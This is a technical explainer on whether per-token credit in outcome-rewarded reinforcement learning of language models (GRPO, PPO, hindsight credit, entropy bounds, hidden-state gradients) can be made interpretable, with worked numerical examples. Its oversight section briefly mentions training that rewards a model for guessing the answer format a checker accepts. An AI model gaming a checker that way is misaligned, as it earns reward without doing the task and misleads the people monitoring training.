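# Whether token-level credit in outcome-based reinforcement learning of language models can be made interpretable

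## How a single reward reaches thousands of tokens

Token-level credit assignment means working out how much each token, or small piece of text, in a language model's output contributed to the score for the whole output. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a model produces an answer, a program or another model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this kind of training for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Usually the score arrives only once, at the end, and the resulting update acts on every token of the working. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute a separate number for each token, some of them using the training gradient. It is still unclear whether a person can rely on any of these numbers to identify which tokens helped and which hurt, and most of the evidence comes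 from 2026 preprints about small open models.

### Sampling and scoring

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and outputs one real number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

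The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker. A trace is one complete sample, including both the reasoning and the final answer. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the length of a trace at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

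The model spreads probability over several possible next tokens at some positions and puts nearly all of it on one token at others. Entropy measures this spread. It is defined as $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. It is zero when one token has probability 1 and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. With natural logarithms, three candidates at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 0.90, while three at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.11. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* that only about a quarter of the tokens in the training traces they examined had high entropy.

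For mathematics and code, a program can score the output by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. It returns an outcome reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The program doesn't check the intermediate steps, so a trace with two errors that cancel out still receives a 1.

### Value, advantage and the policy gradient

The value of a point in a trace is the expected reward if the model continues from there. With rewards of 0 and 1, it is the share of continuations that would end in a right answer. A token's advantage is the value just after the token minus the value just before it, when the model could still have written something else. If a token raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8, its advantage is +0.3.

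When the only reward comes at the end, the value after the last token is the reward itself, so these token advantages, which are the changes in value along the trace, must sum to the reward minus the value at the prompt. If the model solves a problem half the time, the advantages sum to +0.5 in a right trace and −0.5 in a wrong one. Dividing that total correctly among the tokens requires the value at every position, which must be estimated, either by training a second network to predict it or by restarting generation from each position many times and counting the right answers.

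Training can nevertheless go ahead without the division. The aim is to raise the expected reward $J$ by changing the model's parameters $\theta$. The checker offers nothing to differentiate, but the probability of producing a trace does depend smoothly on $\theta$, and the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

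Here $R$ is the reward, $o_t$ the token at position $t$, $s_t$ the prompt and text before it, and $\pi_\theta$ the model's probability for that token. The whole expression is the policy gradient. It contains a sum because the probability of a trace is the product of its token probabilities, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Each term of the sum is a token gradient, the direction in parameter space that would make one sampled token more likely. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) separates the update into these two factors, a direction for each action and a scalar for how good the result was.

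Subtracting a baseline from $R$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the token just chosen. This is because the probabilities of the possible tokens at a position sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the probability-weighted average of the gradients of their log-probabilities is zero. Subtracting the value at that position turns the weight into an estimate of the token's advantage and removes much of the noise.

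The same fact explains why crude weights still work. A token that makes no difference to the outcome appears in both right and wrong traces, so over many samples the pushes up and down on its probability cancel. Multiplying every token gradient by the final reward is therefore correct on average but very noisy in any single trace. In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Jang (2026) corrects his own earlier claim about this noise. He notes that a sum over $T$ tokens has $T$ variance terms and $T(T-1)/2$ covariance terms, so in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the length. At 10,000 tokens, there are roughly 50 million covariance terms. Jang also points out that, with one reward at the end, treating the whole answer as a single action gives the same estimator as treating each token as its own action.

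### GRPO, with four traces

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value at each position. PPO can therefore give each token its own advantage even when the reward is a single number at the end. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao and colleagues dropped the critic because it is typically about as large as the model itself, which takes more memory and computation, and because a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Their replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several traces for the same prompt and compares their rewards.

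Suppose a model produces four traces for the prompt "17 × 6". Two end in 102, which is right, and two in 112. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the right traces get a group advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Every token in a trace receives that trace's advantage.

Some versions skip the division. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, subtract only the mean, which here would give each correct trace +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. In either version, a trace's advantage depends on the other traces in the group. If only one of the four had been right, the standard recipe would have given it +1.73 and each wrong trace −0.58. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage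 would have been zero and the prompt would have contributed nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

Mishra and colleagues state as a theorem that GRPO, which ranks traces against each other, gives every token within a trace the same advantage. They attribute this to rewarding only the output, which slightly overstates the role of the reward. The advantages are equal because their derivation also replaces the value at each token's position with the value at the prompt. PPO, given the same outcome reward, still produces different advantages along a trace. The uniform advantage is therefore a design choice that reduces the computing resources needed for training.

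Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's group advantage estimates the reward minus the value at the prompt. This difference equals the sum of the true token advantages in a trace. GRPO assigns the whole estimated sum to each token, so the number attached to a token does not measure that token's share.

The full GRPO objective also divides by the length of the trace, limits the update for tokens whose probability has already moved far since sampling, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The limit and the penalty can make the update differ from token to token, but neither depends on whether the token made a correct answer more likely.

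### The gradient at the logits

The first stop for the training signal, on its way back from the loss into the network, is the set of logits at each position. The gradient there has a short exact form. For the sampled token $o$, taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p_o = z_o - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_v$ is $p_v$. So the derivative of $\log p_o$ is $1 - p_o$ with respect to the sampled token's own logit, and $-p_v$ with respect to the logit of any other token $v$. Multiplying by the advantage $A$ gives the two cases:

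- for the sampled token: $A(1 - p_o)$
- for every other token: $-A\,p_v$

He and colleagues derive the same expression from the GRPO objective. Ignoring the division by length and the drift penalty, it is exact for the first update after sampling. It is approximate for later updates on the same traces because the model's probabilities have shifted slightly by then.

Now suppose all four traces begin "So 17 × 6 =" and differ only in the number that follows, which is always a single token. At the first position the model gives "So" a probability of 0.6, "Well" 0.3 and "Now" 0.1. After the equals sign it gives "102" a probability of 0.6, "112" 0.3 and "92" 0.1. These probabilities are invented to simplify the comparison.

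| Trace | Sampled token | Group advantage | Push on its own logit | Pushes on the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | So | +1 | +0.4 | Well −0.3, Now −0.1 |
| Right | 102 | +1 | +0.4 | 112 −0.3, 92 −0.1 |
| Wrong | So | −1 | −0.4 | Well +0.3, Now +0.1 |
| Wrong | 112 | −1 | −0.7 | 102 +0.6, 92 +0.1 |

In a trace that reaches the correct answer, the filler word and the decisive calculation have the same advantage. Because their probabilities also match, they receive the same gradient on their logits. A reader couldn't tell from these numbers alone which token mattered.

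Across the four traces, the pushes at "So" cancel completely. At the number, they add up to +2.0 for "102", −2.0 for "112" and zero for "92". The model learns the right thing from the group as a whole, although the values within any single trace don't separate the calculation from the filler. Real traces diverge within a few words and rarely reach the same position twice, so their pushes cancel only on average, over many prompts and updates.

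The pushes vary in size within a trace because they depend on each token's probability. A token the model was 99% sure of gets a push of only 0.01 times the advantage. He et al. show that the expected size of $1 - p_o$ at a position is $1 - \sum_v p_v^2$, which tends to be larger where entropy is high. They also prove that entropy sets an upper limit on how much information, on average, the choice of token can carry about the reward. They claim only an upper limit, since a position can have high entropy because "So" and "Well" are about equally likely, even if choosing between them doesn't affect the reward.

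### Why people want a number for each token

Uniform credit works well enough to have become standard. Shao and colleagues used GRPO to raise a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. One argument for finer credit is that uniform credit wastes gradient on uninformative tokens and dilutes the signal at the decisive ones, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Kazemnejad and colleagues, whose *VinePPO* refines credit within a trace, report beating PPO and other baselines on MATH and GSM8K in up to 3.0 times less wall-clock time. But how strongly each token should count under GRPO is still unresolved, according to Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*.

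The other motive for making token-level credit interpretable is oversight. *InT*, a paper on correcting individual reasoning steps, notes that outcome rewards may discourage correct steps in failed traces and reinforce spurious ones in successful traces. A developer who watches only the average score can't see this happening. If each token had a trustworthy credit value, a person could in principle look at a batch of traces and notice that training was rewarding, for example, a habit of guessing the answer format the checker accepts. That would require knowing both what helped in each trace and what the update strengthened, which may differ.

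*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a forum proposal, suggests that after the checker sets the reward, separate reviewer models read the visible reasoning and decide which steps share that reward. The hope is that models whose written reasoning is faithful would learn faster. Its author describes the proposal as theoretical, with experiments still to come.

### Validity and readability

Calling a token signal interpretable makes two claims about it. One is that the signal is valid, meaning that it measures credit, roughly the change in expected reward from having chosen this token, rather than a related quantity. Zhang warns against merging predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one unspecified "credit". For example, a process reward model is a network that grades reasoning steps, usually using labels that mark whether each step is correct. Lambert's textbook notes that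 such labels do not necessarily track whether the model is on the right path. A true but useless remark gets a good grade without changing the chance of a right answer.

The other claim is that a person who looks at the numbers can understand what they mean. The numbers might be valid and still not meet this standard. The largest value in a trace could fall on a comma or half a word because the model committed to one method over another at that point, and a reader would need to see the abandoned alternatives to make sense of it. Traces are also long. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens on the AIME 2025 competition problems, so a reader would need a summary of the values.

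A valid credit signal may still improve training even if people cannot read it. For oversight, a readable but invalid signal is worse than none because it misleads people. For example, a heat map that highlights the equations and not the filler looks right to anyone who expects equations to matter, but it would look just as right if the model had settled on its answer before writing them.

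## What credit is and how influence differs from it

Checking whether a token signal is valid requires a definition of credit, and reinforcement learning has never had an agreed one. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the credit assignment problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and quote six later descriptions of it. In all six, credit concerns how much a past action contributed to an outcome, but they share no formula. The survey compares ten candidates without deciding which should count as credit.

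### Credit as the advantage of the chosen token

The candidate that fits language models best is the advantage. In the usual notation, with $V(s)$ for the value just before a token and $Q(s,o)$ for the value once the model has written token $o$, the credit of the token is

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over all the tokens the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. So credit is how much better the chosen token is than the model's average choice at that point, and it can be negative. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan et al., 2019) describes the advantage as the benefit of choosing an action over following the usual policy. The policy, or rule for choosing actions, is here the model's next-token probabilities.

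Some researchers use $Q$ itself as the measure of credit, but an example from Pignatelli and colleagues shows why that works badly for explanation. In the example, an agent's first move alone decides whether it reaches a reward. Once it has made the winning first move, every later move has an expected reward of 1, so $Q$ rates them all as highly as the first, even though their advantages are zero.

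Credit also depends on which model continues the trace and on its stage of training. The survey gives the example of picking up a key, which is worth nothing if the agent won't then open the door. Similarly, the words that open a proof by induction have positive credit only if the model finishes such proofs more often than it finishes the alternatives. If training makes the model better at induction, the credit of those words rises even though the text is the same.

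Pignatelli and colleagues do not count the ordinary advantage as a causal measure, because it is generally a statistical association between actions and outcomes. In a self-contained answer to a maths problem, however, the association is causal. The model picks each token at random, with known probabilities that depend only on the text so far, so no hidden factor can affect both the choice and the outcome.

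This no longer holds when the model uses tools or acts in an outside environment. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden coin flip determines the action and the observed reward is always 1. Two causal explanations fit everything an observer can see, but the action helps in one and hurts in the other, so no analysis of the logged text could tell them apart.

### Outcome influence and training influence

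Outcome influence is how strongly the answer in a trace, or the answer's probability, depends on a token, whether or not the token helped. Suppose a model is about to finish a correct solution and the next token determines whether it writes the answer as "1/2" or "0.5". That token has a large outcome influence because the final text depends entirely on it, but its credit is zero if the checker accepts both forms. A token that turns a right answer into a wrong one also has a large outcome influence, but its credit is strongly negative.

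Training influence is how much the model's later behaviour changes because the training loss included a given token. Measuring it would mean training two copies of the model, one with the token's term in the loss and one without, and comparing their behaviour. The result depends on the learning rate and the rest of the batch, so it describes the update as much as the token. A filler word with no credit can still have training influence, for instance by making the model more likely to produce that word.

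The reinforcement learning literature uses these words differently. Pignatelli and colleagues define the credit assignment problem as estimating the influence of an action over an outcome, and they use "influence" as a general term for whatever number a method attaches to an action. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) likewise define credit assignment as measuring an action's influence on future rewards. Under both definitions, a signed advantage is a kind of influence.

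Using "credit" and "influence" interchangeably is harmless only when the measure has a sign. The survey's list includes one that doesn't, the distributional advantage, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of rewards after an action and the distribution before it. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. If the value before a token is 0.5, a token that guarantees success has a credit of +0.5 and one that guarantees failure has a credit of −0.5, but the KL divergence is 0.69 for both. According to the survey, nobody has shown that this measure works as a proxy for credit in practice. It is safer to keep the two terms separate when judging token signals, because a signal can accurately track how much the outcome depends on a token without distinguishing help from harm.

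### A filler word and a digit

Two hypothetical token positions show how much credit can differ from the training gradient. At the first, the model writes "So" or "Therefore", each with probability 0.5, and answers correctly 60% of the time in either case. At the second, it writes "7" with probability 0.98 and "1" with probability 0.02. It answers correctly 60% of the time after "7" and never after "1".

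The value before the digit is 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588, so the credit of "7" is 0.6 − 0.588 = 0.012 and that of "1" is 0 − 0.588 = −0.588. The last column of the table shows the push on the token's own logit in a right trace with a group advantage of +1. This push equals 1 minus the token's probability.

| Token | Probability | Success rate after it | Credit | Contrast with the other token | Push in a right trace |
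|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.50 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Therefore | 0.50 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 60% | +0.012 | +0.6 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0% | −0.588 | −0.6 | never in a right trace |

Ranked by the push, "So" comes out 25 times as important as "7". Ranked by credit, "7" has a little and "So" has none.

A short piece of algebra explains the mismatch. Let $p_o$ be the probability of the chosen token and $\bar{Q}$ the average success rate after the alternatives, weighted by how likely the model is to write each. Since $V = p_o Q_o + (1 - p_o)\bar{Q}$,

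$$A_o = (1 - p_o)\,(Q_o - \bar{Q})$$

Credit is the probability that the model would have chosen a different token, $1 - p_o$, multiplied by how much better the chosen token is than those alternatives. For "7" this is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, and for "So" it is 0.5 × 0 = 0. The push in a single trace also contains $1 - p_o$, but multiplies it by the group advantage, which is the same for every token in the trace. The push therefore lacks the second factor of credit, which separates a decisive digit from a filler word.

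### What many samples recover

Training still works because the missing factor returns in the average. Consider one fixed position and the logit of one token $v$. The reward-weighted push on that logit is $R(\mathbb{1}[o=v] - p_v)$, where $\mathbb{1}[o=v]$ is 1 when the sampled token is $v$ and 0 otherwise. The average of $R\,\mathbb{1}[o=v]$ is the chance of writing $v$ and then succeeding, $p_v Q_v$, and the average of $R$ is $V$. So

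$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,(\mathbb{1}[o=v] - p_v)\big] = p_v Q_v - p_v V = p_v\,A_v$$

The average push is the token's probability times its credit. Mesnard and colleagues write the policy gradient as a sum over all possible actions, each weighted by its expected return. Applying this form to softmax probabilities gives the same result.

With the numbers above, 30% of samples contain "So" and succeed, each pushing its logit up by 0.5. Another 30% contain "Therefore" and succeed, each pushing the logit of "So" down by 0.5. The remaining samples fail and contribute nothing, so the average push is zero, as expected for a token without credit. For "7", 58.8% of samples succeed and push its logit up by 0.02, so the average push is about 0.0118, or 0.98 × 0.012.

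Even this average differs from credit. The average push on "1" is 0.02 × −0.588, or about −0.0118, the same size as the push on "7" with the opposite sign. But writing "1" lowers the expected reward 49 times as much as writing "7" raises it. To recover credit, one has to divide the average by the token's probability, which magnifies the noise for the rare tokens that tend to matter.

A single sample is much less informative than the average. The push on "So" is +0.5, −0.5 or 0 depending on the draw, with a standard deviation of about 0.39. Bringing the standard error down to 0.01 would take about 1,500 samples from the same position, and real traces rarely reach the same position even twice. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) describes the same difficulty in reinforcement learning generally, where one often has to judge credit from a single trajectory, although it should ideally take account of the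 other ways the run could have gone. The sum over many traces is enough for the optimiser, but it doesn't help a person who wants to know about one token in one trace.

### The choice of baseline

The table has two correct numbers for how much "7" helped, 0.012 and 0.6, because they use different baselines. The credit of 0.012 compares "7" with the model's usual behaviour, which is to write "7" nearly every time. It is also the most that training at this position could add to the success rate, because a model that always wrote "7" would succeed 60% of the time instead of 58.8%. The contrast of 0.6 compares "7" with "1". A person checking the working would probably care more about the contrast, since it measures how much a slip here would lower the chance of success.

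Zhang's survey defines credit as the expected difference in reward between the action taken and an action drawn, from the same state, from a reference distribution that the researcher must declare. The token "7" gets a credit of 0.012 when the reference is the model's own probabilities and 0.6 when it is the token "1". Zhang also asks researchers to declare which policy continues the trace, which checker scores it and how they handle the remaining randomness, because changing any of these changes the credit.

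A poor choice of reference can hide a mistake. In the earlier multiplication, the model answers 17 × 6 with "102" (right, probability 0.6), "112" (wrong, 0.3) or "92" (wrong, 0.1). The credit of "112" is −0.6 when measured against the model's average, but zero when measured against "92", because both answers are wrong. Someone who tested "112" by swapping in only "92" would conclude that writing "112" did no harm.

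Another baseline is the text with a step deleted. SPRO, a training method that Zhang describes, removes a reasoning step and uses the resulting drop in the probability of a correct answer as the step's credit. If a later line restates the step's result, the drop may be small even though the model could not have written that line without the step. The drop is then a reasonable measure of whether the finished text still needs the step, but a poor measure of whether choosing the step raised the chance of success at the time.

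### Credits along a trace add up

With the model's own average as the baseline, the credits in a trace sum to the reward minus the value at the prompt. The rule is exact when a model writes text without calling any tools, because its next state is then just the old text plus the new token. With $V_0$ for the value at the prompt and $V_t$ for the value after token $t$, the intermediate values cancel:

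$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_t - V_{t-1}) = V_T - V_0 = R - V_0$$

If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, the token credits in a correct trace sum to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, the mean credit is 0.00006 per token. GRPO without division by the standard deviation would instead assign about 0.6 to each token, for a total of about 6,000.

We can infer little about individual tokens from the mean. If only 20 tokens in the trace made any difference, they would average 0.03 each and the rest would have zero. Credits can also be much larger than the total when they have opposite signs, so even a correct trace can contain a token with a large negative credit. For example, a trace might rise from 0.4 to 0.9 on a good idea, drop to 0.2 on a slip, and climb to 1 after the model corrects the slip. Those changes are +0.5, −0.7 and +0.8, which sum to 0.6.

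By this rule, if a proposed set of credits doesn't sum to the reward minus the starting value, at least one of them is wrong. Passing this test proves little, because giving every token 0.00006 passes. The test also applies only to this definition of credit. Shapley values, a method from game theory that Zhang covers, average a segment's contribution over every order in which the segments could be added, and they sum to the whole reward, with no starting value subtracted. If a trace contains replies from a search engine or another tool, the value can jump when a reply arrives. Such jumps are part of the total but belong to no token that the model wrote.

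### Judging a token after the outcome

The advantage looks forward from a position and averages over everything that might follow. Harutyunyan and colleagues turned the question round: given the outcome, how relevant was the action? Their tool is the hindsight probability $h(o \mid s, R)$, the probability that the model had chosen token $o$, given that the trace ended with reward $R$. They compare it with the ordinary probability $\pi(o \mid s)$. By Bayes' rule,

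$$\frac{h(o \mid s, R)}{\pi(o \mid s)} = \frac{P(R \mid s, o)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

so the ratio is above 1 when the token made the observed outcome more likely and below 1 when it made that outcome less likely. "So" appears in half of the right traces and half of the wrong ones, and its ratio is 1 either way. Every right trace contains "7", so its hindsight probability there is 1, against an ordinary probability of 0.98, which gives a ratio of 1.02. Among wrong traces the share containing "1" rises from 2% to about 4.9%, a ratio of 2.43.

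Taken alone, the ratio is closer to outcome influence than to credit. A high value can mean that the token made success more likely or that it made failure more likely, and one needs the reward to know which. Harutyunyan and colleagues bring the reward back in and prove that the advantage is the average of

$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(o \mid s)}{h(o \mid s, R)}\right) R$$

over traces in which the model chose $o$. For "7" this is 0.02 in a right trace and 0 in a wrong one. Since 60% of the traces with "7" are right, the average is 0.012, which matches the credit in the table.

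The method's main attraction is that the expression for "So" is zero in every trace, whereas the reward-weighted pushes cancel only over many traces. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) likewise note in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that hindsight credit assignment does not update actions that have no effect on reaching reward.

The value for a single trace still depends on the reward scale. If the checker gave −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer, "7" would get +0.03 in a wrong trace, because it made that failure slightly less likely. The average would remain correct for the new scale, but a reader would see a different value for the same token in the same text. The proof also requires that every possible reward could follow the action. "1" never leads to success, so it fails this condition, and the expression gives it zero credit when its true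 credit is −0.588. A larger practical obstacle is that, as He and colleagues point out, a language model does not directly provide the hindsight probability. Estimating it takes either extra continuations from alternative tokens or a second model trained for the purpose.

Mesnard and colleagues treat the same problem as separating skill from luck. They imagine Alice, who joins a football game with strangers, plays badly and wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. With a reward of +1 for winning, ordinary policy gradients make all of Alice's actions more likely. A standard baseline doesn't help, because before the game Alice couldn't know how good Megan was and would have put the odds at even. They therefore estimate Megan's skill after the game and include it in the baseline. The expected result is then already close to +1, so Alice's play gets almost no credit. Adding this information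 leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as Alice's actions did not affect it, and never increases the variance of the advantage estimate.

In a self-contained answer, the luck lies in the tokens the model draws later. Suppose the model has written "7", and we could rerun the trace with "1" instead, keeping all the later random draws the same. If the original trace was right, the rerun fails and the difference is 1. If the original was wrong, both fail and the difference is 0. Over many traces with "7", the differences average 0.6, the contrast in the table, but no single trace has a difference of 0.6. Mesnard and colleagues distinguish what would happen if the agent took an action from what would have happened if it had acted differently in this particular run. Credit as an advantage is the first kind of quantity, while the claim that this answer would have been wrong without this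 "7" is about the particular run, and may be true of one trace and false of another with the same text up to that point.

### What entropy limits

Hindsight probabilities are expensive, but the entropy of the next-token distribution comes free with every trace. He and colleagues connected the two to prove their upper limit on the information a token can carry. They began with the mutual information between the next token and the reward, given the text so far. This quantity measures how much the outcome would reveal about which token the model chose. They showed that it equals the average KL divergence between the hindsight probabilities and the ordinary ones:

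$$I(o; R \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(\cdot \mid s, R)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

It follows that the information cannot exceed the entropy $H(o \mid s)$. Learning the reward removes some of the uncertainty about the token, and entropy is all the uncertainty there was:

$$I(o; R \mid s) = H(o \mid s) - H(o \mid s, R) \le H(o \mid s)$$

The two sides are equal only if the outcome, together with the text so far, settles exactly which token the model wrote.

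The bound on information also limits credit, defined as an advantage, when rewards are 0 or 1. The mutual information is the average, over tokens, of the KL divergence between the reward distribution after a token and the one before it. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared change in success probability is at most half of that divergence. The mean squared credit at a position is therefore at most half the mutual information, and so at most half the entropy. If the model is almost certain of its next token, the typical credit at that position must be small.

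Entropy only sets an upper limit on how much information a token choice can carry about the reward. The choice between "So" and "Therefore" has an entropy of 0.69, measured with natural logarithms, but carries no information about the reward. The choice between "7" and "1" has an entropy of about 0.098 and carries 0.018. Ranking the two positions by entropy therefore puts them in the wrong order. The limit is also no help at positions with entropy above 0.69, because no choice can carry more than 0.69 about a reward that is either right or wrong.

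The bound also holds only on average over the tokens at a position. In a failed trace containing "1", the logarithm of the hindsight ratio is about 0.89, nine times the entropy of the position, and the token's credit is −0.588. The average stays low because the model rarely writes "1". Someone who skipped low-entropy positions when looking for the cause of a wrong answer would miss this one, even though it fully explains why that trace failed.

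Entropy also has no sign. If the outcomes were reversed, so that "7" led to success 40% of the time and "1" always did, the credit of "7" would become −0.012 and that of "1" would become +0.588, but the entropy and the mutual information would not change. He and colleagues therefore take the sign from the trace's reward, reinforcing every token in a right trace and suppressing every token in a wrong one. They call this sign coarse, and it can be wrong for an individual token. For example, the slip that dropped the value from 0.9 to 0.2 has a credit of −0.7, but this rule would reinforce it because the trace later recovered.

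## What theory says a token's gradient carries

The gradient that training produces at every token depends on the reward, unlike entropy. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that this gradient already approximates how expected reward depends on the model's internal state. If that held for individual tokens in individual traces, one might estimate each token's credit from the gradients that training computes anyway.

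### The gradient at a hidden activation

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called hidden activations, for every token position in the text. The next layer computes new activations for a position from those at the same position and, through a mechanism called attention, those at all earlier positions. An output matrix turns the last layer's activations into logits.

Backpropagation computes the training update by applying the chain rule backward from the loss through the layers. This also produces the hidden-state gradient, the derivative of the training objective with respect to the activations at one token. The gradient is a vector whose entries each give the rate at which the objective changes with one activation. Asadulaev and colleagues call the gradient a costate, a term from control theory.

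The paper tries to explain why GRPO works at all, since by its account classical theory predicts that critic-free methods will fail when credit has to propagate over long sequences. It argues that the backward pass does part of the critic's job. The paper doesn't propose this as a way for people to read traces, but a gradient-based credit score would depend on something like this claim being true.

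### A rollout with smooth actions

The argument starts from a process that is easier to differentiate than text. At each step the system is in a state $s_t$ and takes a continuous action, which depends on that state and on random noise. The state and the action together determine the next state, $s_{t+1}$. The noise is the only source of randomness, its distribution does not depend on the parameters, and all the functions are smooth. For any fixed draw of the noise, the final reward is therefore a smooth function of every earlier state. The costate $\lambda_t$ is the derivative of the reward from step $t$ onward with respect to $s_t$. Without discounting, the chain rule gives

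$$\lambda_t = Dr_t + (Df_t)^\top \lambda_{t+1}$$

where $Dr_t$ is the effect of the state on the immediate reward and $Df_t$ describes how the next state responds to this one, including through the action. When the only reward comes at the end, $Dr_t$ is zero until the last step, and the recursion carries the slope of the final reward back through the sequence.

The central result is that costates average to the gradient of value:

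$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_t \mid s_t = s] = \frac{\partial V_t(s)}{\partial s}$$

This follows because the noise has the same distribution whatever the state is, so the derivative of the average reward equals the average of the derivatives.

Suppose a controller halves its distance from a target at each of two steps, while noise with mean zero disturbs it. The reward is minus the square of the final distance $s_3$. The slope of the reward at the end is $-2s_3$, and the two halvings multiply it by 1/4, so the costate at the start is $-0.5\,s_3$. From a distance of 4, the average final distance is 1, so the average costate is −0.5, which equals the slope of the value there. But if noise makes a run end at 3, the costate is −1.5, and if a run overshoots to −1, the costate is +0.5, so a single run can give the wrong sign even when all the assumptions hold.

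GRPO multiplies a reward by the gradient of a log-probability. This uses the size of the reward but not its slope, so GRPO does not compute this costate. Asadulaev and colleagues connect GRPO's gradient to the costate using a 2012 result by Michael Fairbank and Eduardo Alonso. If the action is a smooth function of the state plus noise of a fixed shape, the two kinds of gradient have the same average.

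Their application of this result to GRPO has a gap. They apply it at each token, using the reward received at that step. With an outcome reward, the immediate reward is zero before the last token, so both sides of their equation are zero there, while the real GRPO term is not. Replacing the immediate reward with $Q$, the expected final reward after the action, fixes this if $Q$ is smooth in the action. For text, $Q$ isn't smooth because tokens are discrete, with no action halfway between "7" and "1".

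### The gap at each sampled token

Sampling from a vocabulary can also be written with external noise, but the proof for smooth rollouts doesn't carry over, because the derivative of the average reward no longer equals the average of the derivatives. Suppose the model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "7" if it falls below $p$, and "1" otherwise. For a fixed draw, a tiny change in an activation moves $p$ slightly and almost never changes the token. The derivative of the reward is therefore zero in almost every run, and so is the average of these derivatives. But the success rate rises with $p$ if "7" is the better digit.

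Asadulaev and colleagues reply that a transformer, the standard design for language models, has a second route from one token to the next. Later positions read earlier activations through attention, and backpropagation can follow this route with the sampled tokens held fixed. They split the full dependence of one position on the previous one into this attention part, which training computes, and a part that runs through the sampled token, which it misses. To give the missing part a size, they replace the discrete token with a smooth blend of tokens. They then derive the bound

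$$\|\text{missing part}\| \le C\,\sqrt{\frac{H_t}{\log |V|}}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at position $t$ and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If the model is nearly certain of its next token, a small change in the logits hardly alters the blend, so little is missing. They add that pretrained models have low entropy at most positions and that GRPO's drift penalty tends to keep it low.

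The constant $C$ depends on the vocabulary size, the sharpness of the blend and the sensitivity of the layers, so the bound doesn't give an absolute error at any particular entropy. In the main theorem, errors also accumulate over later tokens, each multiplied by the sizes of all the links in between. If every link stretched the signal by 1%, an error 1,000 tokens away would grow about 21,000-fold. Links that shrink the signal prevent this growth, but they also shrink any useful information from the end of the trace.

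### The final layer has no links to later tokens

The theorem has a more basic problem. Asadulaev and colleagues define their costate at the final layer, $L$, and write the network's forward computation as

$$h_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{Block}^{(l)}\big(h_{1:t}^{(l-1)}\big)$$

So the activations at layer $l$ depend on layer $l-1$ at this position and earlier ones. Applying the equation repeatedly, the final-layer activations at position $t+1$ depend on lower layers and eventually on the tokens themselves, but never on the final-layer activations at position $t$. Those go only to the logits for token $o_t$. With the tokens held fixed, the derivative of $h_{t+1}^{(L)}$ with respect to $h_t^{(L)}$ is therefore zero, and every link in the proposed recursion vanishes. What remains is

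$$\hat\lambda_t = A\,W^\top (e_{o_t} - p_t)$$

where $A$ is the group advantage, $W$ the output matrix, $p_t$ the vector of next-token probabilities and $e_{o_t}$ a vector with 1 at the sampled token and 0 elsewhere. The bracket contains the familiar pushes on the logits. At the final layer, then, the hidden-state gradient is the logit gradient in other coordinates. It contains no contribution from later tokens and ranks fillers above decisive digits as readily as the logit gradient does.

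Gradients at lower layers include contributions from later tokens, because later positions attend to those activations. The recursion from each token to the next still fails there, because position $t+2$ can attend to position $t$ directly, without going through $t+1$, and activations in the same layer never depend on each other. A correct recursion would have to treat the stored activations of all layers together as the state. The errors are in the formula for the derivatives and the theorem built on it, and backpropagation still computes the derivatives correctly.

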